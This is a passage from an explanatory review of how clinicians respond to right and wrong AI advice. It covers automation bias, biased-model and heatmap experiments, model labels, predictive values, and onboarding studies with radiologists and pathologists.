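Residents in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine follow-up, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, where the wrong estimate was too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Fourth- and fifth-year residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were about as accurate when the estimate was wrong (89.3%) as when it was right (90.7%).

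The early-stage residents had a written description of the contrary evidence, so a failure to find the lesion can't explain their errors. They may have skimmed the description, or read it and trusted the AI's estimate more. Their confidence in the AI suggests the latter. On a five-point scale, their median confidence fell from 4 for right estimates to 3 for wrong ones, which suggests that they sensed a conflict but often sided with the AI. Among the advanced residents, the median fell from 5 to 1.

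Lack of skill probably explains part of the difference. Even when the estimate was right, the early-stage residents put only 44% of the cancer cases in the correct BI-RADS group. A resident who can't interpret a description has little basis for questioning a machine's estimate.

An accident in another experiment shows that people can also miss or disregard plain evidence without AI advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), 21 clinicians and trainees read children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four records each participant read, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a decision. In one record, the researchers forgot to delete a sentence stating that the child had autism, and the software wrongly suggested that the child did not. Two of the six participants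 who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the record without it. These numbers are far too small to show that the software caused errors. The three unassisted participants who decided wrongly either missed the sentence or went against it.

Leroy and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Confidence averaged 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, while accuracy on the same decisions was 57% with the software and 67% without. Participants were no less confident when the software was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31).

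Other research gives less support to the idea that wrong advice raises confidence. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice. Two found that wrong advice made clinicians less confident in their decisions, and one did not. The rise in confidence therefore has the weakest evidence of the four steps.

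A clinician's confidence before seeing the advice may matter more. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that in the Dratsch experiment, the inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often and were the least confident in their own ratings. Self-confidence protects patients only when the clinician's judgement is sound, because it can also lead a clinician to dismiss a correct warning.

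### Good advice, taken and ignored

Clinicians who are willing to change their answers can be misled by wrong advice, but they can also benefit from correct advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians an electrocardiogram and a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment. After each answer, they either read a prepared response from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then revise their answer.

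The average score rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Physicians initially did worst on the first question. Only 12% chose the correct answer, which was to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days.

The physicians were clearly willing to change their first answers. But the trial was not designed to test their response to wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether they could tell good advice from bad. Goh and colleagues found that by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test in response to the same prompts. That recommendation would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had made. The trial also had no group that answered twice without AI, and it used a single patient story.

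Large screening trials give a better idea of the overall balance of benefit and harm, because they include the AI's errors at their real rate. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the software didn't flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The trial found no such increase, with 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible polyps and in 40.4% without it.

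The evidence of harm is weak compared with these trials, and Sánchez describes it as coming from smaller or non-randomised studies. Gommers, who worked on *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, makes a similar argument. In that study, 12 screening radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. In RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, Gommers acknowledges that overreliance could cause missed cancers and needless recalls, but considers the risk of erroneous advice relatively low because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. This view is compatible with the experiments with seeded errors, which concern what happens when the advice is wrong.

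Some of the same studies also show the effects of underreliance. In the Dratsch experiment, the radiologists chose a different category from the AI's in about one in five cases where the AI was right. Sánchez describes a trial of difficult diagnostic cases in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must have rejected much good advice or failed to ask the questions that would have produced it.

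Jackson and colleagues report a similar pattern elsewhere. In one study, AI support for reading chest X-rays did not improve clinicians' diagnoses. In hospitals that had introduced AI, clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Advice can neither mislead nor help clinicians who accept it only when they already agree with it.

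In the Spanish consultations, doctors agreed with the AI's suggestions more often when they could see them, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. The doctor's first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion in 52.1% of assisted consultations, compared with 39.2% of unassisted ones, where the suggestion stayed hidden. Matches with wrong suggestions also rose, from 15.8% to 20.7%. Doctors with assistance included the correct diagnosis among their final three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, after adjustment. Assisted consultations took 10.7% longer. The unassisted doctors could not consult the reference works they would have in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

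### Who is most susceptible, and when

Inexperienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice more often than experienced ones, although the evidence is more mixed than the mammography results suggest. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which looked at expertise. Two reported that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Five found that experts agreed with AI less often overall, whether it was right or wrong, and five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement.

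Six studies in the review found that AI improved non-experts' performance more than experts', two found the reverse, and nine found similar improvements. Novices make more mistakes that good advice can correct, so the clinicians most exposed to bad advice may also benefit most from the software. Keeping it away from trainees would protect them from its errors but also deprive them of those corrections.

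In the autism experiment, trainees made the right decision in none of the four cases where the software was wrong, while fully trained clinicians did so in four of six. When the software was right, the trainees were right in 11 of 16 cases and the trained clinicians in 9 of 16. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as a healthy scepticism among experienced clinicians that may sometimes become excessive. The first comparison includes only ten decisions, and one more correct answer from the trainees would have raised their score from 0% to 25%.

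Experience seems to protect better against some errors than others. The advanced residents easily rejected wildly wrong risk estimates that contradicted a written description. The very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment did much worse when given wrong categories for real images. The screening readers in the Taib study had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed far more cancers when the software marked nothing. Senior clinicians can compare a strange recommendation with what they know, but when a mark is missing, they have no recommendation to question. Training for experienced staff might therefore concentrate on cases the AI doesn't flag.

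Clinicians' attitudes to AI also affect how they respond to its advice. In two of the reviewed studies, clinicians with negative attitudes agreed with the AI less often, and in two others such clinicians accepted advice more often when told that it came from a person. One study linked greater trust in technology to more agreement. None of the studies tested whether these attitudes made decisions better or worse, so they don't show whether teachers should encourage trust or caution.

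The way AI advice is presented can make clinicians more likely to follow it. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed more with AI advice when it was phrased as an instruction than when it only described the situation. In another, showing the AI's level of certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the certainty shown was high.

Clinicians are less able to check the AI's advice against their own judgement in hard cases, but the AI also has more opportunity to help. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant raised diagnostic accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. They also found that doctors who did worst without assistance gained 34.8 points, while those who did best had no clear gain.

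Much of this pattern could be an artefact. The researchers judged a case's difficulty by how often unassisted doctors got it wrong, with only about three attempts per case. If those few doctors got a case wrong by chance, it would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would appear to improve on it even if the AI had no effect. Likewise, if they got a case right by chance, it would count as easy, and the assisted doctors would appear to do worse. Cusacovich and colleagues call the findings hypothesis-generating, and a new trial could test them by grading the cases beforehand.

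Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts the most trouble when a clinician has several things to do at once, as in an emergency department at night, but there is little clinical evidence on the effect of workload. In the Spanish trial, the assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had seen many patients in the previous two hours, but the result was not statistically significant (P = .08) and concerned overall accuracy, not the acceptance of wrong advice. The doctors also worked from home, in a quiet room, on one patient at a time. Jackson and colleagues did not find workload among the commonly studied factors, and only two of the 45 studies they reviewed took place in real clinical care.

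## What manuals, labels and explanations can teach

Manufacturers usually try to prevent these errors by documenting a system's strengths and weaknesses. The fullest document is the instructions for use, a manual that medical-device law generally requires them to supply. It covers the software's purpose, the patients it suits, its performance in testing and any warnings. The manual for the chest X-ray software might include a warning that the software sometimes marks the ends of ribs.

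Clinicians may also receive a one- or two-page summary of an AI system. Google introduced the Model Card, which lists a system's training data, intended uses and performance. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) compares the card to a recipe with nutritional facts and notes that it gives no practical guidance on using AI in the clinic. Sendak and colleagues adapted the card for clinicians as the Model Facts label. They based its format on the boxes that list a drug's benefits and risks for patients, and added advice on when to use a system's output and when not to.

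Clinicians need manuals and labels because they can rarely tell from a system's output whether it was designed for the patient they are treating. A risk of 12% looks the same on the screen either way. Mingels gives the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. When researchers used it to help choose initial treatment, it led to inadequate recommendations.

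### What clinicians want to know

Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024, and showed each of them a Model Card, a Model Facts label and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist for the same model. TRIPOD-AI is a reporting standard for scientific papers about prediction models.

The clinicians wanted to compare their own patients with those in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it included and whom the developers had left out. One wondered whether a model trained only on patients with N1 cancer, an early stage of spread to the lymph nodes, would suit a patient with N2. Another wanted to know about exclusions such as pregnancy or a body mass index over 30, because doctors overlook these in practice.

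They also wanted performance figures they could use to make decisions. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity didn't suit the question. Others preferred to see false positives and false negatives, and to know when an output was good enough to act on.

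Clinicians and AI experts both wanted the documents to state the software's limits specifically. The AI experts thought developers often described them too vaguely, partly because people without clinical training can't easily judge which limits matter. Some experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside its scope. Clinicians were divided on this, and one pointed out that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. A hard age limit would prevent some bad advice, but some patients over the limit would miss advice that could have helped them.

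The participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the Model Card least. But they thought the label lacked essential information, including the size of the training data. They wanted a short document with more information, and proposed a brief summary inside the software with further detail on request. Several clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read much.

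The clinicians in the study stated preferences but did not use a label to make a decision. All eight worked in specialist hospitals, and Mingels already knew some of them. Mingels also cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the performance table on a Model Facts label. Adding the figures that clinicians request may therefore help little unless someone teaches them how to use those figures.

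### From the label to the patient

Suppose a label gives a tool's sensitivity and specificity as 90% each, so that it flags 90% of patients who have the disease and clears 90% of those who don't. A doctor with a flagged patient has a different question, which is how likely this patient is to have the disease. The answer is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the prevalence, the share of patients tested who have the disease:

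positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 patients:

| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 80 |
| **Chance that a flagged patient has the disease** | 18 of 116 (16%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
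| Missed | 2 | 20 |
| **Chance that a cleared patient has the disease** | 2 of 884 (0.2%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

The tool classifies 90% of patients correctly in both columns. A doctor who infers that 90% of its flags are correct would be right only if half the patients had the disease. In the low-prevalence clinic, five flags in six are false, but only about one all-clear in 440 is wrong. In the high-prevalence clinic, most flags are correct and one all-clear in 37 is wrong. A doctor who works in both should give a flag more weight in the high-prevalence clinic and an all-clear less.

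A flag with a low predictive value can still be useful. At 2% prevalence, the flag raises a patient's chance of disease from 2% to 16%, which may well justify a scan.

A manufacturer could print predictive values for several levels of prevalence so that doctors don't have to calculate them, but doctors would still need to know the local prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity can also vary from place to place, for instance because a specialist hospital sees more advanced disease.

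Even a correct predictive value is an average over many patients. Suppose 69 of every 100 spots marked by the X-ray software are real nodules, including 60 of the 70 in open lung but only 9 of the 30 beside the end of a rib. A doctor looking at a marked spot beside the end of a rib should assume a 30% chance that it is a nodule, not 69%. A label with only the overall figure would encourage doctors to rely too much on marks beside rib ends and slightly too little on marks in open lung.

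A warning about ribs would help if the doctor remembered it. But the doctor may read the manual when the hospital installs the software and not meet the problem until months later. Participants in Mingels's study expected clinicians to skip or forget disclaimers, and some thought clinicians would do the same with pop-up warnings.

The doctor must also recognise the error on the film. The warning that the AI "may mark the ends of ribs" describes one kind of error, but it doesn't teach anyone to tell a rib end from a small nodule. Being told of a failure also seems to work less well than meeting it in practice. Mingels's participants suggested adding e-learning and practice sessions.

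*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, proposes seven questions to ask before trusting a tool, including which decision it changes, whether the developers studied similar patients, and who bears the consequences when it is wrong. These are good questions for a hospital choosing a tool or a doctor new to one, but a doctor can't tell from the answers which individual outputs are wrong.

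### Explanations that should reveal an error

Software can avoid some of these problems by displaying an explanation beside each output. The explanation concerns the patient being treated and appears when the doctor is making the decision. It may be a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, or a written argument for a diagnosis. It is meant to help the doctor notice when the AI is relying on something irrelevant and reject its advice.

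Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial, published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this hope. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it.

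According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians assessed two patients without AI and then six with AI ratings. Some ratings came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

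| | Rating alone | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| **Biased model** | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the heatmaps' benefit under the biased models was not statistically significant. Even if the 2.2-point difference was real, the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased advice.

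To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to know that the colours show what influenced the rating, see that they lie over bone, and conclude that the rating deserves little weight. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that patients' demographics could bias AI, so many may have had no reason to look for a fault. The participants also weren't radiologists, who might have found the heatmaps easier to interpret.

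### Heatmaps that reduced errors

Breast radiologists did much better with heatmaps in a study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read the same 200 mammograms first alone, then with the AI's recommended category, and finally with the category and a heatmap, with at least a month between readings. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

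When radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed the altered recommendations in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they recorded an answer before seeing the AI's category, they wrongly switched to it in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced readers improved most, and their rate of following wrong advice given at the start fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

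On the films with unaltered advice, the radiologists were right 90.1% of the time with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% alone, so there was no sign that they had simply become hostile to the AI.

The improvement among junior readers is less certain than the percentages suggest. That group had only two radiologists, whose wrong decisions fell from 25 to 12 out of 60. The heatmap reading also came last, after everyone had seen the films twice and worked with the AI once. The study had no group that used the AI twice without seeing a heatmap, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

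The researchers created the errors by changing the AI's recommendation after it had analysed the film, which may also have helped. If the heatmap still came from the original analysis, as the design suggests, it could contradict the altered recommendation. For example, a "suspicious" label might appear beside a heatmap that highlighted almost nothing. When a real system wrongly classifies harmless tissue as cancer, the heatmap will probably highlight that tissue and so appear to support the error.

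Heatmaps added little in another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions. Accuracy was 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so a strong general claim for or against heatmaps would be premature.

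### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

An explanation can improve decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong, because it makes the advice more convincing. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a 2024 study in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a local explanation, such as a box around the suspected pneumonia, or a global one, which showed similar images from earlier cases.

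| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct when the advice was right** | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| **Correct when the advice was wrong** | 23.6% | 26.1% |

With local explanations, physicians spent less time considering the AI's advice than with global ones and were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy was 7.5 points higher when the AI was right and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong, so local explanations would produce more correct diagnoses as long as the AI was right in more than a quarter of cases. The comparison doesn't show whether either type is better than no explanation.

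Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared AI advice with and without explanations in an experiment with 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for a net gain of about 3.3 points. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would reduce the net gain to about 1.9 points with the same mix of cases. In both versions, explanations made the students follow the AI more without helping them recognise its errors.

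Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Each group of 37 answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (Solan, 2026, *Study*). The misleading explanations often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion.

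Students answered 21% of questions correctly without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence, from 1.42 on a three-point scale to 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

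Teng and colleagues conclude that, for novices on this kind of task, the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit of correct ones. The results make that conclusion hard to generalise. Judging by the figures, students in the misleading group chose the promoted wrong option on about 64% of questions, yet those who received correct explanations chose the right option on only 23%. If students simply believed whatever they read, the second figure should have been much higher. The misleading explanations may have supported a particular option more forcefully than the correct ones did.

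The questions were also very hard for these students. A score of 21% is about what guessing would produce with five options, so most had little knowledge they could use to test an argument. And because the comparison group received no AI help, the trial can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice in it.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. The Michigan and Milan researchers added heatmaps to advice that clinicians could already see, whereas the chest X-ray study compared two types of explanation. Some studies also leave out cases where the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice, a limitation stated in the paper, so its favourable result can't show what explanations do when the advice is incorrect.

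The effect of an AI's explanation probably depends a great deal on the clinician's own knowledge. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the explanations for bad advice were convincing. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researcher Xu suggests that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use its explanation to form an opinion.

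Xu's account fits the students in the Teng trial, who had little knowledge to check against, and the breast radiologists in Milan, who had much more. It fits the Michigan trial less well, because the biased advice misled clinicians who were right 73% of the time on their own. They may have known enough to diagnose the patient but not enough to interpret a heatmap. In the chest X-ray study, local explanations made radiologists, too, accept advice faster, so expertise in reading images doesn't fully protect them.

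The content of the explanation also matters. A box shows the doctor where to look, but a box round the end of a rib looks the same as one round a nodule. A heatmap centred on the collarbone is evidence of a mistake, but only someone who knows how to read heatmaps will notice it. A course could teach clinicians that a heatmap shows which part of the image the AI relied on and can't confirm that its conclusion is right. These experiments varied the explanations and not the teaching, so they don't show whether such a lesson would have helped the Michigan clinicians reject the biased ratings.

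## Building a mental model before first use

Onboarding should give clinicians an accurate mental model of an AI system before they first use it on patients. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah wrote in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024) that researchers still understood little about how to introduce these systems to people without a technical background. Much of the evidence on how people learn an AI's weaknesses comes from studies outside medicine, often with paid online workers who were not responsible for patients.

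### What a clinician needs to know

For the chest X-ray software, an accurate mental model might look like this (the details are invented):

| | What the doctor knows | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | The software looks for nodules and nothing else | An unmarked film may still show a collapsed lung |
| **Data** | It sees today's film, but not last year's film or the patient's notes | Only the doctor can check whether a spot is old |
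| **Threshold** | It marks every spot that it scores above 30 out of 100 | A mark may represent only a weak suspicion |
| **Typical misses** | It overlooks some nodules behind the heart | The lack of a mark there is weak reassurance |
| **Typical false alarms** | It marks the ends of ribs | A mark beside a rib needs a second look |
| **Error boundary** | It is reliable in open lung and unreliable where a spot overlaps bone or the heart | The doctor knows when to accept a mark and when to question it |

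The threshold is probably the least familiar item. If the hospital raised it from 30 to 50, the software would mark fewer harmless spots but miss more nodules. A mark would then be stronger evidence of a nodule, and no mark would be weaker evidence that the lung was clear. A doctor who works at two hospitals with different thresholds would have to interpret the same mark differently at each.

### What pathologists asked for

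Cai, Winter and colleagues (*Hello AI*, 2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions on prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the AI did well and badly, what its medical point of view was and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. For example, a pathologist who knows that a colleague grades cancers severely can allow for it.

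In a later case study, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sorted these requests into four groups:

- **Capabilities and limitations:** how well the AI performs overall, and on the cases that people find difficult.
- **Functionality:** what information it uses, such as whether it has the patient's history.
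- **Medical point of view:** who supplied the answers it learned from, and whether it tends to grade cancers too leniently or too severely.
- **Design objective:** whether its designers put finding every cancer ahead of avoiding false alarms, and whether they meant it to work alone or with a person.

The AI's medical point of view matters because pathologists often disagree about how to grade a prostate cancer, so an AI's grade can only be right by some expert's standard. Several pathologists who later used the system said they took it more seriously because specialists in urological cancers had set that standard.

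### From information to a rule

When the team at Google tried to write onboarding slides answering these questions, it found that it often didn't know the answers. Pathologists asked how the AI coped with difficult types of tissue, but nobody had labelled the cases by type. Knowledge of the AI's stranger mistakes was scattered among the engineers. For example, the AI sometimes marked half of a gland as cancer and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do. A user who saw this without warning might also stop trusting the AI's better predictions.

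The team had performance figures for the AI, but pathologists didn't know how to act on them. To decide whether to trust the AI on a type of case, they also had to know how often they got such cases wrong themselves. So the team compared the AI with general pathologists and found that it was much better at telling grade group 1, the least aggressive cancers, from grade group 2. In the slides, the team advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it chose group 1, because pathologists tended to grade these cancers too high.

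This rule addressed underreliance by specifying when pathologists should give the AI more weight. The slides also covered the AI's weaknesses, but participants most often named the rule as the useful part.

Twenty pathologists read the slides and then graded biopsies with and without the AI, with a short reminder of the slides in each of the study's eight weeks. Seventeen completed a survey at the end, and nine of them mentioned the rule. Cai and colleagues compared their accuracy with that of the other eight:

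| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentioned the rule (9)** | 71% | 78% |
| **Did not mention it (8)** | 69% | 72% |

The difference was statistically significant with AI (P = .003) but not without it (P = .48). The pathologists who mentioned the rule were therefore about as skilled as the others, but they seem to have gained more from the AI. That doesn't prove the rule helped them. The researchers thought of the comparison only after the study, and pathologists who already used the AI well may have remembered the rule because it matched their experience. Accuracy on cases between groups 1 and 2 would be a better test, since the rule should have made little difference elsewhere.

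Nearly half of the pathologists didn't mention the rule, despite the weekly reminders. One found it hard to absorb the slides before seeing how the tool worked, and another thought they should have reread the slides after using the tool for a couple of weeks. Cai and colleagues suggest building reminders into the clinician's daily work.

### Error boundaries that people can learn

Some AI systems fail in ways that are easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a computer game in which paid online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Workers could accept its judgement, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. Or they could press a button that gave the correct answer but earned them nothing. The researchers generated the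 rule for defects at random, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

One worker's game shows how this learning can go. Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. After a costly mistake, the worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker then learned to override Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally realised that colour was irrelevant. After about 45 rounds, the worker made few mistakes.

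A worker whose mental model is too narrow, such as "Marvin fails on small red circles", will rely too much on Marvin for small blue circles. If the worker had concluded that Marvin failed on all small objects, they would have relied on it too little for small squares. A doctor who sees the X-ray software wrongly mark the end of one rib could make either mistake, by distrusting the software only on that rib or by distrusting every mark near bone.

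Bansal and colleagues varied three things, with 25 workers in each version of the game:

- **Simplicity.** Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles.
- **Number of features.** Workers generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible explanations for each error.
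- **Consistency.** In some versions Marvin always failed on the objects inside its error boundary, and in others it failed on only 85% or 70% of them. As long as it made no errors outside the boundary, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time and eventually reached 100%. When it failed on 85% of objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, the share stayed close to half.

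The last result is the most relevant to medicine, because a clinical AI will make at least a few errors in every kind of case. However, the payments may have exaggerated the difficulty. With a 15% error rate outside the boundary, accepting Marvin's judgement there earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. A worker who pressed the button every time lost almost nothing, so they had little reason to learn the boundary.

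The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which probably removed some honest slow learners. And they deliberately left expertise out of the game. A radiologist can often see for herself that a spot runs into a rib, but the workers could judge an object only by Marvin's record.

An AI's errors can look random to a clinician even when they follow a rule. Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor and an AI often have different information. If X-ray software failed only on films from one older machine, a doctor who couldn't see which machine had taken the film would notice only that the software was sometimes wrong. Telling the doctor about the machine during onboarding and labelling its films could solve this problem.

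The most accurate AI isn't always the best one to work with. Suppose one program misreads 8 films in 100, in no pattern a doctor can recognise. A doctor who accepts all its readings will be right on 92. A second program misreads 10 in 100, and these are exactly the films with a spot beside the end of a rib. A doctor who knows this, reads those ten films alone and gets eight of them right will be right on 98. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider this trade-off between accuracy and predictable errors when they choose between models. Developers would also have to keep the errors to the same kinds of film, since an update that changes them makes the user's mental model obsolete.

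*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) suggests something similar, based on a strategy game. The researchers made an AI fail in particular situations, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the failure were better at choosing when to use the AI. They could also prevent the failure by luring the enemy to another part of the map. In the same way, if X-ray software did badly on films taken in bed, a doctor could order a standing film for any patient able to stand.

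Both experiments used games, and the idea has had little testing since. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that few researchers have compared different patterns of AI error.

### An onboarding experiment with radiologists

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested onboarding on the people who would use the software. The participants were 16 radiologists, one nuclear radiologist and three residents from seven Dutch hospitals. They looked for lung nodules on CT scans, estimated the chance of cancer and recommended follow-up. The AI marked nodules, classed each as benign or malignant and showed its confidence level.

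All 20 participants first took a tutorial on the AI's abilities and common pitfalls. The tutorial's three teaching scans showed obvious cancers, false positives (harmless spots that the AI had marked) and false negatives (nodules that it had missed). Ten participants received only this information. The other ten took a "reflective" version, in which they also answered four questions about what they expected the AI to do and received feedback on their answers. The tutorial pointed out the AI's errors, unlike a simulation with seeded errors, where clinicians have to notice them.

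Each participant then read seven more scans, first alone and then with the AI, and could change their answers. Half of each group saw only the AI's output, while the other half also saw an explanation that listed each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location.

The researchers measured mental models by asking the radiologists 11 questions about what the AI could and couldn't do, with "yes", "no" and "I do not know" as the possible answers. The average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it (P < .001). Guessing randomly between "yes" and "no" would give an average of 5.5, so the tutorial taught the radiologists a good deal. However, they answered the questions right after the tutorial, so the scores don't measure how much they would remember weeks later on a busy shift.

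The reflective tutorial did no better than the informative one. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the explanations were already clear, or that radiologists reflect without prompting. With ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a small or moderate difference. Scores didn't rise further after the radiologists used the AI on seven scans, which the researchers take as a sign that onboarding is needed. But seven scans is very little experience, and the radiologists apparently didn't learn the correct answers as they went, so they had little chance to find out where the AI failed.

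After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists changed their nodule count in 27 of 140 assessments, the estimated chance of cancer in 32 and the recommended follow-up in 12. The type of tutorial made no significant difference to any of these. Seven follow-up recommendations went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, raising the number of correct recommendations from 94 to 100.

These figures are weak evidence about overreliance, because every patient in the study had lung cancer. Most changes added nodules, raised the estimated chance of cancer or made follow-up earlier. Such changes tended to be right on these scans, but a radiologist who accepted every AI mark without thinking would have made them too. The researchers didn't check whether the added nodules were real, although the AI had marked at least one false nodule on four of the seven scans.

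Most importantly, the study had no group without onboarding. Radiologists who had never seen a tutorial might have changed the same 12 recommendations, or more, or fewer. The study therefore shows that a short tutorial can improve radiologists' knowledge of an AI, but it did not test whether onboarding changes their decisions.

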